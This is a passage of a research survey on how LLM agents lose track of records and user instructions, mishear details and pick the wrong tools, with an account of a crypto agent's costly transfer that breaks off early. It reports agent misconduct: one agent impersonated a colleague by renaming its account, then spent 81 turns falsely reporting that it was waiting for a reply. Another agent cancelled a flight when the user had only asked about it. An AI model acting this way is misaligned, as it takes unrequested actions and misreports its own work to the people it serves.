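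*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also found the smaller, additional loss. The study asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. The more errors a model saw, the more often it made new ones, even when each answer was scored from its current total. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Removing the earlier history helped models that did not reason, much as hiding the planted entry helps a model that rereads the request. The Northwind agents had little room to reason, because their replies could contain only a structured decision and were limited to 700 tokens. Agents that reason first might resist the planted error better.

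Reminders can help a model without locking in a choice. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, found that GPT-5's success rate fell from 72.5 percent on tasks needing five calls to 15.0 percent on tasks needing 20. They also made each tool add a list of all the values found so far to its usual result. With the list, GPT-5's success rate on a set of five-call tasks rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent. The list included wrong values as well as right ones, but unlike a lock, it let the model choose among them.

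Longer workflows are not always harder. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated company on workflows given in one round or in several. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate was lower with several rounds (50.0 percent) than with one (61.3 percent), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's was higher with several (50.0 percent) than with one (42.5 percent). The two sets contain different tasks. Each new round also comes with fresh instructions that can name the record again, which the agent in the Northwind workflow does not get.

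Errors also persist when nobody plants them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

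Wang and colleagues also had Claude examine 95 failed runs of teams of agents. The first error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Claude estimated from the records that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of runs. No human annotators confirmed this estimate, and nobody reran the agents with such a checker, but it is consistent with the result of the rereading experiment.

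It is harder to settle how often an agent should check. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which distortion grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, and concludes that returning to the source material about every nine steps is enough to control it. That would be too late for Northwind, because the email goes out at step 4. An agent that changes records needs to check before any consequential write call, however few steps it has taken.

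Rereading the original request can also cause an error if the user has since changed it. If the user had said "Sorry, I meant Northwind Labs" after step 2, the check would have switched the agent back to Northwind Global.

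## Lost and withdrawn instructions: a clinic's appointment assistant and users who change their minds

Rereading the original request helps an agent only while that request still holds. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant for a morning appointment, and several messages later the assistant books 15:30, having lost a constraint that still applied. Another patient asks for Dr Haddad, then writes "actually, anyone is fine, I just want the earliest slot". The assistant keeps the withdrawn constraint and books Dr Haddad in three weeks' time. Both errors are instruction drift rather than binding drift, because neither assistant has moved to the wrong patient's record.

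A withdrawn instruction is harder to spot afterwards. A search of the conversation would find no source for 15:30, but it would find the patient's request for Dr Haddad. Whoever checks the call also has to work out whether a later message cancelled that request.

### A clinic with invented patients

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, an assistant that books, moves and cancels medical appointments. It runs on GPT-4o and has eight tools. Fixed rules screen each message before it reaches the model, and answer emergencies and requests for medical advice or a diagnosis with prepared text. The tools add their own checks. For example, each slot identifier is tied to a provider, so the assistant cannot book one doctor into another doctor's slot.

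Hasan and colleagues ran the tests without patients, using 680 scenarios they generated and a database of 30 invented patients and 60 invented providers. Each scenario sets out the conversation, the expected tool calls and the forbidden behaviour, and software grades the results. The paper compares these results with an 85 percent success rate for human receptionists, but that number is an industry estimate and no receptionist attempted the scenarios.

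CareConnect made 3,462 tool calls, of which 94.8 percent were correct, and completed 624 of 680 scenarios (91.8 percent). It did worst at changing existing appointments (88.5 percent). Hasan and colleagues sorted the 56 failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | 21 | The patient wanted, say, a provider with no free slots that day, and the assistant did not find an alternative in time |
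| Context drift | 18 | The assistant lost track of earlier constraints or preferences, in conversations of more than six turns |
| Ambiguous dates | 11 | The patient said, for example, "next Friday" on a Thursday |
| Other | 6 | Rare cases such as malformed input or two bookings competing for a slot |

The 18 cases of context drift probably include both forms of instruction drift. Hasan and colleagues define the category by lost constraints, but they also report that long conversations failed mainly when the patient changed their mind partway through. These cases make up only 2.6 percent of all scenarios. The rate must be higher among long conversations, but the paper doesn't report how many scenarios ran past six turns. If 100 did, the rate would be 18 percent.

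Hasan and colleagues also report that validation caught every wrong call before it reached the database. This is hard to reconcile with the date failures, because an assistant that searches the wrong Friday gets back real slots, and a booking for one of them would pass every check the paper describes. Those scenarios may have failed before the booking, or the claim may cover only calls that would have corrupted the data.

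### From single calls to whole tasks

CareConnect made an average of 5.1 calls per scenario. If errors are independent, the chance that every call in a scenario is right is 0.948⁵·¹, or about 76 percent, by the same arithmetic as pass^k. About 160 of the 680 scenarios should then have contained a wrong call, but only 56 failed.

One possible explanation is that the assistant corrected some calls after a check rejected them and still completed the booking. Another is that the errors clustered. An assistant with the wrong date may use it in the search, the booking and the confirmation email, making three wrong calls in one failed scenario. If all 179 wrong calls fell in the 56 failed scenarios, those scenarios would average about three each. The published totals fit either explanation. But the paper's definition of success requires accurate parameters, and if the graders applied it to every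 call, clustering would have to explain the whole difference.

The emergency filter does not explain the difference. If none of the 150 safety scenarios involved a tool call, the other 530 would average 6.5 calls each, and independent errors would leave about 71 percent of them free of mistakes. CareConnect completed 90.6 percent of them, so the gap would be wider.

Completion rates can also be much lower than step-by-step scores suggest. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one, the user asks when the "big game" is and explains that it is a Lakers game in October only if the agent asks. The best agent resolved 69.6 percent of requests but got all three right in only 39.8 percent of conversations. If errors were independent, it would have got all three right in 34 percent (0.696³),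 so failures were slightly clustered within conversations. The completion rate may have stayed close to that estimate because an agent could not make up for a failed request later in the conversation. As graded by a language model, all nine models also did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request.

### Adding, replacing and deleting

CareConnect's failure counts mix several kinds of long conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a test called IntentFlux in which they control exactly what the user changes. They represent the user's wishes as a set of goals, *G*, and allow three edits:

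- **Add:** *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}. The patient also wants a morning slot.
- **Delete:** *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}. The patient no longer minds which doctor it is.
- **Replace:** *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}. The patient wants Thursday instead of Tuesday.

The grader compares the agent's answer with the instructions that remain after the user's last edit. The outdated information consists of values that the user later replaces and extra demands that the user later withdraws. Zhang, Cao and colleagues kept a withdrawn demand only if obeying it would change the grade, because otherwise an agent could follow a cancelled instruction and still pass.

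They ran eight models on 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, writing and function calling, with another language model playing the user. The table shows the share of tasks on which five of the models got full marks.

| Model | Final request given at once | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
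| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 20.0% |

The scores in the first column understate how well Gemini 3.5 Flash did, because a third of the tasks ask for captions or summaries, which are graded on a sliding scale, and the model never got full marks on any of them. The conditions in the last column are harsh. In a larger trial with the same settings, conversations with many changes averaged 37 turns, far more than most people would spend on booking an appointment.

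Longer conversations might lower scores even if the user never changed anything. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then added messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation was as long as the one in which the request changed. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Tasks | Final request alone | Same length, no changes | With changes |
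|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 46.9 |
| 21 function-calling tasks | 95.2 | 95.2 | 66.7 |
| 21 mathematics tasks | 95.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Extra turns lowered scores by 4.4 points overall, and changes lowered them by another 26.5. In mathematics, the extra turns accounted for the whole drop, which the researchers attribute to the model committing to an answer too early. In function calling, the extra turns did not lower scores.

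The comparison rules out length as the main cause, but it does not show that outdated instructions cause the rest. In the control, the complete request arrives in one message, while in the changing conversations the model has to assemble it from many. Models also do this badly when the user withdraws nothing, so the need to assemble the request probably accounts for some of the 26.5 points.

### When the new value goes in the wrong slot

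Function calling was the only type of task on which more changes did not lower the score. In the larger trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 65.7 percent of 105 such tasks with few changes and 70.5 percent with many, but this five-task difference could easily be chance. The model still did much better when it received the final request at once, solving six to nine more of the 21 function-calling tasks in the main test than when the user changed things.

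Zhang, Cao and colleagues read through conversations to see what went wrong. When the user deleted a goal, agents often correctly left it out. When the user replaced a value in a function-calling task, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong slot. For example, if a patient asks for Wednesday 9 December at 10:00 and then types "make it 11", an agent could change the date to 11 December instead of the time to 11:00.

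| | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 2026-12-09 | 10:00 |
| Correct update | 2026-12-09 | 11:00 |
| New value in the wrong slot | 2026-12-11 | 10:00 |

The faulty call is valid, and the clinic may well have a free slot on Friday. The agent wrongly applied the change to the date and left the old time in place.

In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of outdated values for conversations in which a user changes a request, such as moving an alarm from 07:00 to 06:30. Of the turns in which the user changes something, it is the percentage in which the agent's calls contain at least one parameter value that the change overwrote. The faulty clinic call still contains a time of 10:00, so the measure would count it as a failure to update, just as it would if the agent had ignored the patient completely. A developer would need to read the call to know whether the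 agent missed the message or misunderstood it.

A change to one request can also make an agent lose track of another. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested voice agents whose users changed their requests while tools were still running. On average, the agents delivered 80 percent of the required results when users changed nothing, 74 percent when users withdrew a task, 68 percent when they changed the priorities, and 59 percent when they added a task. The bigger problem for these agents was keeping track of everything the user still wanted.

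### Keeping a list of what still applies

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also built a fix called StateForge. After each message, a tracker model updates a list of current requirements. It removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. For instance, if the patient no longer needs Dr Haddad, the tracker must also remove "the earliest slot is 28 December", because that date came from Dr Haddad's calendar. The software then leaves the earlier conversation in place and inserts the list just before the newest message, so the main model reads it after the older messages.

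The table gives Qwen3.5-122B's average scores on the 125 tasks, with a moderate number of changes except in the last row.

| What the model received | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Conversation with a rolling summary | 35.4 |
| Full conversation | 36.7 |
| Conversation compacted in two phases | 39.2 |
| Full conversation and StateForge's list | 46.7 |
| Full conversation and a perfect list | 54.9 |
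| Final request alone | 77.8 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss, and a perfect list would have recovered less than half. Ordinary summaries made little difference, probably because a summary can keep both the old and new values without showing which applies.

The tracker's removal of outdated conclusions may not have caused the improvement. In a rerun, the researchers compared StateForge with plain recaps that used the same number of model calls. The best recap scored 44.1 and StateForge 42.8, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer could therefore start with a recap, which is simpler to build.

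Users can supply the recap themselves with little effort, as when a patient finishes with "so, any doctor, the earliest morning you have". In 100 simulated tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel, the same model scored 69.7 when it received the final request directly and 59.4 when the request changed along the way. When the simulated user ended by restating everything they now wanted, the score was 72.0. The share of tasks completed perfectly was 19 percent in all three conditions, so the restatement helped the model complete more parts of tasks but did not increase the number it completed perfectly.

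### Changes the user never announces

In IntentFlux, the user always states each change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in Drift-Bench++, which adapts an online shopping test and the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The user's opening message contains a deliberate fault, such as a missing detail or a false assumption. The user also has limited patience, which each question reduces and a rejected proposal reduces further. Once it runs low, the agent has to act on what it knows.

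The user's goal may change when their patience falls below a set level, or when a question from the agent makes them reconsider. The user does not state the new goal in full, so the agent has to find out what it is. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded with and without these changes.

| Tasks | Agent | Goal stays fixed | Goal can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Never asks questions | 73.4% | 49.9% |
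| Shop | Can ask questions | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| Airline | Never asks questions | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Airline | Can ask questions | 62.5% | 55.3% |

Asking questions helped in every case, but changing goals still caused failures. In the shop, about 72 percent of the failures by the agent that could ask questions ended with a result that matched a goal the user had given up. In the airline tasks, about 41 percent did.

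Some of these failures are not instruction drift in the ordinary sense. If a customer privately decides on a different flight and doesn't mention it, an agent that books the old one has followed every instruction it received, and a human clerk would probably have done the same. Drift-Bench++ mainly tests whether an agent can draw out what the user wants now. Success depends heavily on the user. In the shop, the agent that could ask questions succeeded 77.3 percent of the time with users who relied on others for guidance and 41.3 percent with users who avoided decisions.

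Zhang, Chao and colleagues also looked for these problems in real use, in 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on a commercial agent platform. They had two language models judge whether the user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the two models strictly agreed, 23.7 percent showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable sessions without it.

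The 23.7 percent includes users who worded their first message badly as well as users who changed their minds. An agent may have handled either correctly, so the figure is not the rate at which agents drift. The sample also leaves out every session with only one user message, because a correction needs an earlier message to correct. Outsiders cannot check the result because the researchers do not name the platform, release the data or disclose how the platform determined what its users wanted. The data are better evidence that real users often revise their requests than of how often agents then get them wrong.

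### Guessing too early

One explanation for lost instructions is that long conversations dilute a model's attention. To write each token, a language model assigns weights to the earlier ones. After examining some typical failures, Zhu and colleagues argue that old constraints and irrelevant chat take up weight that should go to the latest values. Their system keeps each overwritten value but marks it as stale for the model.

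These failures also occur in short conversations, so length cannot fully explain them. Hasan and colleagues estimate that an average CareConnect booking takes about 800 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, a small fraction of GPT-4o's context window.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that spreading instructions over just two turns can be enough to make models perform worse. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message, without ever changing or withdrawing anything. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance fell by an average of 39 percent. The effect could be large on the function-calling tasks, which came from the Berkeley test.

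| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5% | 98.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The models did just as well when they received all the reworded pieces together (middle column), so the rewording did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues attribute it to four behaviours. Models attempt a full answer before they have all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely too much on those earlier answers. They give more weight to the first and last messages than to the ones between, and they write long replies that introduce more assumptions.

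In a clinic, this might begin when a patient writes "I need a blood test" and the assistant offers Tuesday at the main building. The patient replies that the appointment has to be after work. The assistant changes the time but keeps the main building, which the patient never chose, and three messages later the building looks like a settled part of the request.

The models became much less consistent. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by an average of 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. A patient who typed the same messages on two different days could therefore get the right appointment on one and the wrong one on the other. Turning down the randomness in the models' output barely helped.

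*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a later paper on repairing conversations, similarly suggests, based on earlier studies, that models may give too much weight to past wrong turns. It cites a finding that removing all of a model's own earlier replies sometimes does no harm.

### Old instructions that compete with new ones

Newer models cope well with a single correction. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested conversations in which users reveal details, revise them or switch to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0 percent of a set of mathematics problems when it received each one in a single message. That fell to 97.0 percent after two revisions, 96.0 percent after two late details, 87.5 percent after two task switches, and 80.5 percent with two of each.

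These drops are much smaller than those in IntentFlux, where the conversations are longer and contain withdrawn demands chosen because they affect the grade. A patient who changes the day once probably faces little risk with a current model. The risk rises when the patient makes many changes or moves from one task to another.

Losing track of the current request explains only part of the drop. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user now wanted, it was right 96 percent of the time after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches. They also gave GPT 5.5 a perfect recap at every turn of some database tasks. This raised its accuracy after task switches from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when it received the request in one message. StateForge's perfect list also left a gap. In both experiments the old conversation was still in the context,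 so it probably interfered even when the model had the right instructions.

Researchers disagree about what to change. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand, not a lack of ability. It argues that larger models will not close the gap and proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used no second model and instead trained small models to respond to a gradually revealed request as they would to a complete one. The trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. This supports the view that models already have the ability, but weakens the case that they need a second model.

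Training on changing requests has been less successful so far. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to track what the user currently wants in its reasoning. Its score on conversations with changing requests rose from 29.6 to 46.1, but its score on requests given all at once fell from 74.5 to 71.8.

A clinic that cannot retrain its model could instead use one model to keep a list of the patient's current requirements and another to write the booking call from that list alone. The second model would not see that the patient once asked for Dr Haddad. But if the list left out the patient's request for a morning appointment, the second model could not recover it and might book 15:30.

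## Misrouting and misheard details in voice assistants

An assistant on a smartwatch must first detect whether someone is talking to it and then identify which of its skills the person wants, whereas the clinic's assistant was already dealing with a patient who wanted an appointment. The smartwatch assistant makes both decisions from a transcript that may contain mistakes. If it picks the wrong skill, the result can range from an unwanted weather forecast to an unwanted phone call.

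### Requests a smartwatch could not place

*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studies a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant can make phone calls, summon emergency help, log drinks and blood pressure, set reminders and answer general questions. When no skill matches an utterance with enough confidence, it falls back on a generic reply, which happened in 6 to 7 percent of requests over six months.

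After removing duplicates, empty transcripts and replies from the middle of a dialogue, the researchers labelled the remaining 3,030 failed utterances by hand.

| What the utterance was | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant for the assistant | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| A clear request for a skill the assistant has | 24.1% | Run the skill |
| A clear request for something it cannot do | 3.4% | Explain the limit |
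| An unclear request, or several at once | 1.9% | Ask a question |

Many of the utterances in the first row are background sound, including a line that seems to come from a drug advertisement telling viewers to ask their doctor or pharmacist.

Schneider and colleagues tested a two-stage pipeline for sorting these failures. The first stage decides whether the speaker was addressing the assistant. If so, the second stage either chooses one of 18 skills or labels the request as unavailable or unclear. In one version of the second stage, a separate model first retrieves the five most likely skills, and a language model then chooses among those five and the two labels.

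The study compared small language models with embedding classifiers, which convert an utterance into a list of numbers representing its meaning and apply a simple statistical rule to those numbers. The table shows accuracy at each stage when the language models' prompts contained no worked examples.

| Classifier | Addressed to the assistant? | Which skill, from all 18? | Which skill, from five candidates? |
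|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding classifier | 91.3% | 84.0% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 87.7% | 75.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 87.6% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 63.5% | 75.9% | 71.7% |

At the first stage, Qwen scored below the 70.6 percent that a watch would get by never answering. Its published precision and recall imply that it treated about half of the utterances not meant for it as requests, and adding examples to its prompt lowered its accuracy to 44.8 percent. Larger language models would probably do better, but the researchers wanted models that were fast and needed little enough computing power for this kind of device.

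The data do not measure how often the assistant misroutes requests overall, because when it matches a request to the wrong skill with high confidence, it runs that skill and the request never reaches the fallback.

### When the right skill is not on the list

Retrieving five candidates lowered the accuracy of all three language models, by 3 to 8 percentage points. One possible reason is that the list sometimes left out the right skill, so the model had to choose a wrong skill or one of the two labels.

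The model chooses the right skill for *r* × *a* of all requests, where *r* is the share of requests for which the list includes the right skill and *a* is the share of those for which the model chooses it. If *r* is 80 percent, the model fails on one request in five even when *a* is 100 percent. Schneider and colleagues did not measure *r*, so they offer skills missing from the list only as a possible explanation. This explanation is plausible because the retriever learned from the assistant's own training phrases, and the assistant had already failed to match these requests.

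Repantis, Gawde and colleagues measured both factors in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026). They ranked 370 functions from the Berkeley test by how well their descriptions matched each request, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick exactly one from the top of the ranking. In one version, a small trained program decided how many functions to show for each request.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right overall |
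|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues conclude that shorter lists help the model choose, but part of that gain may arise because the requests for which a short list includes the right tool are probably easier. Overall success was higher with five tools, especially for requests whose right tool ranked second to fifth. For those requests, the shorter list included the right tool only 62.3 percent of the time, and when it did, Claude chose correctly 76.8 percent of the time. Its overall success rate on them was therefore about 48 percent, compared with 60.9 percent with five tools.

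Claude had to pick one of the options it was given, so it made a wrong call whenever the correct one was missing. Adding a "none of these" option could let it ask a question instead in some of those cases.

### The router with fewer errors

Schneider and colleagues argue that developers should judge a router by how much harm its errors cause, not by how many it makes. If it picks the wrong skill, the assistant does something the user never asked for, and if it responds to background speech, it interrupts a conversation. If it labels a good request as unclear, the user only has to answer one question. The damage is greatest when a request for information triggers a change. In one reported case, a user asked only about a flight's terms and the assistant cancelled the flight.

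In an example with invented figures, two routers each handle 1,000 requests for skills the assistant has. Each question to the user adds 1 penalty point, and each unwanted action adds 20.

| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Right skill | 920 | 850 |
| Wrong skill | 60 | 10 |
| Labelled unclear | 20 | 140 |
| Error rate | 8% | 15% |
| Total cost | 60 × 20 + 20 = 1,220 | 10 × 20 + 140 = 340 |

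Router A makes about half as many errors but costs more than three times as much. If an unwanted action costs *W* questions, Router B is the better choice when

60*W* + 20 > 10*W* + 140,

or when *W* is above 2.4. An unwanted action only has to be as annoying as three questions for the router with more errors to be better.

Two of the study's first-stage classifiers show a similar trade-off, with accuracies of 90.8 and 90.4 percent. Their published precision and recall imply that the first would respond to about 188 of the 2,138 utterances not meant for it and ignore about 89 of the 892 real requests. The second would respond to only 59 but ignore 232. The second would be less intrusive, but on a watch that summons help, an ignored request could be the most harmful error. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that missed emergencies are especially damaging, although they score every error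 equally. A developer would need to weight errors differently for each skill, since delaying an emergency call does more harm than asking "Did you mean the weather?"

### Long menus and similar tools

The smartwatch has 18 skills, but an office agent may have many more tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic figures for one system in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic also lists choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

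Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, examined the effects of number and similarity. Li asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, to pick the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy was above 90 percent with up to 20 skills and about 20 percent with 200. Li describes the decline with the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*n*/κ)^γ),

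where *n* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ was about 84. Li calls the drop a "phase transition", but the fitted curve falls fairly steadily, to about two thirds at 50 skills and two fifths at 100.

Similarity between skills greatly reduced accuracy even in small libraries. Both models were right every time with 20 distinct skills, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, such as one for calculating a sum and one for calculating an average.

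Similarity may also explain much of the decline in large libraries. Li drew the skills from 40 categories with five skills in each, so the library of 200 contained all five from every category. A model that always found the right category but guessed among its five skills would score 20 percent, about what both models scored. The effect was smaller in *Beyond Perfect APIs*, where confusingly similar function names lowered average accuracy by less than five points. Still, a developer whose agent keeps choosing the wrong tool should probably merge or rename the tools that overlap before cutting the number.

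### Handing requests to other agents

In a multi-agent system, a request can also go to the wrong agent. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 software projects and found 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. The largest group of these, 22.0 percent, involved coordinating and running the agents. It included 62 reports of poor coordination or failed handoffs, and cases where a managing agent did not delegate a request to the right specialist.

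Tool issues made up 9.2 percent, or about 87 reports, and came in four kinds.

| Tool issue | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails while running | 41 | A group chat of agents crashes when it calls an outside tool |
| The call is invalid | 28 | The system tries to call functions named after its agents, which do not exist |
| An agent selects the wrong tool | About 18, together with the next row | An agent uses tools registered for another agent |
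| The arguments do not fit the schema | See above | A manager sends structured data where the tool expects text |

These are shares of reported problems, not failure rates, and they probably understate value errors. A call to a nonexistent function produces an error message that a developer can report, while a valid call to the wrong tool may go unnoticed. One report that Rehman and colleagues filed under coordination describes a value error in which the agents kept using example.com even though the user had specified a web domain.

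### One wrong character

Some of the smartwatch's requests went wrong before they reached any router. The speech recogniser turned two cups of coffee ("Tassen") into two buttons ("Tasten"), and "maximum volume" into "decimal volume". Those mistakes are easy to spot because they make no sense, but a misheard surname or confirmation code can look normal. If it matches another customer's record, the agent may change the wrong booking.

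The usual measure of speech recognition does not separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. The word error rate is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and *N* is the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says "My booking number is B K four four seven one", which is ten words. If the recogniser drops "is", the error rate is 10 percent and the booking number survives. If it hears "nine" instead of "one", the error rate is also 10 percent, but the agent looks up BK-4479.

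*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 speech recognition systems on whether software could recover exact values, such as phone numbers, from their transcripts. The test has 300 recordings of 85 people dictating workplace messages, with an average of about five values per recording. A phone number without its hyphens passes, but a changed digit or unit fails.

The best system recovered 91.8 percent of the values, but it got every value right in only 68.7 percent of recordings. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3 percent, ranked twelfth at recovering values. Across all 19 systems, the two rankings had a weak correlation of −0.28. An earlier version of the study reported −0.73, using 12 systems and a different way of counting word errors, so the correlation depends on the method. The systems recovered 93.7 percent of numbers, dates, times and amounts,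 but the median system recovered 63.1 percent of email addresses and 55.0 percent of postal addresses.

Misheard details appear to cause failed tasks. *EVA-Bench* includes seven voice agents in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model reads it. The agents' accuracy in transcribing names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks they completed. Agents that correctly transcribed fewer than 70 percent of these details completed 37 percent of tasks, compared with 60 percent for the rest. The language model also matters. Of two agents with the same recogniser, the one using GPT-5.4 completed 61 percent of tasks and the one using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 47 percent.

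Some voice tests are too lenient to catch these errors. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) has a language model judge each argument and instructs it to accept numbers within 5 percent of the correct value. That margin is reasonable for an estimate of distance, but it would also count a $104 payment as correct when the right amount is $100.

### Spelling it out

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave agents spoken versions of the τ²-bench tasks and instructed them to ask the caller to spell a misheard name. The agents still often got names and email addresses wrong, which stopped them from verifying the customer's identity. This was the main obstacle in the 91 failed conversations that the researchers reviewed.

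Of the 77 failures that reviewers blamed on the agent, 26 came from transcription errors and 29 from faulty reasoning, so better transcription alone would not prevent them all.

Accents affected some agents far more than others. On the shop tasks, the success rate of xAI's agent fell from 48 to 30 percent with accented callers, while Google's fell only from 45 to 44 percent. Both agents process audio directly instead of reading a transcript. In *EVA-Bench*, a French accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for agents that read transcripts, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of the three speech-to-speech models. Processing audio directly may therefore help, but it does not always prevent accents from lowering performance. Both studies used synthetic voices, so the figures for real speakers could differ.

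*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests whether a voice agent can ask for a missing detail over the phone and write it correctly to a database. The simulated caller is cooperative, spells accurately when asked and corrects mistakes. Each of the 200 tasks runs three times, once on an ordinary line, once with heavy noise, and once with interruptions and restarts. The agent passes a task only if the value is exactly right in all three runs. An agent that received the same requests as text passed every task, while four voice agents passed between 14 and 41 percent.

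| Detail | Tasks passed, average of three of the voice agents |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Postal addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow strict formats, which probably helps the agents rule out some mishearings.

Checking a value often failed to correct it. Three of the agents that Ray and Barres analysed corrected only 24 to 37 percent of the wrong values they checked. Agents often repeated the mistake or made up a different value. Among 347 values that were wrong at first, agents corrected 10 percent without any check, 26 percent after reading the value back, 24 percent after asking for the spelling, and 35 percent after doing both. The agents chose when to check, so these differences may partly reflect how difficult the values were.

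A fixed procedure worked better than leaving the choice to the agent. When the prompt told agents to get the spelling, read it back, correct it and confirm it before saving, they passed 37 to 54 percent of tasks, but calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The extra time is worthwhile for a confirmation code, though a caller might not accept it for every detail.

Errors also add up when a call involves several details. On tasks with several details, agents following the procedure got everything right 64 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when software checked each value before the agent moved on and let it retry the wrong ones. An airline can check a confirmation code this way because the right code is already in its database. It has no record of a new customer's email address to check against, and email addresses are among the details voice agents most often get wrong.

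## The $450,000 transfer: an agent that forgot what its wallet held

A cryptocurrency wallet's balance is on a public ledger that an agent can read at any time, unlike a caller's new email address. On 22 February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde read its wallet's balance correctly, then sent a stranger 52.4 million coins instead of about $300 worth. Nik Pash, who built the agent, wrote the most detailed account of what happened, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (2026). He traces the mistake to a crash earlier on the day of the transfer.

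### From a crash to a gift

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. He gave the agent an account on the social network X, trading tools and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to turn this into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that trades largely as a joke) called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5 percent of the supply. When someone on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send that person the coins and post a cutting comment.

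On the day of the transfer, events ran as follows:

1. Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. When he wrote to it, he got an error message.
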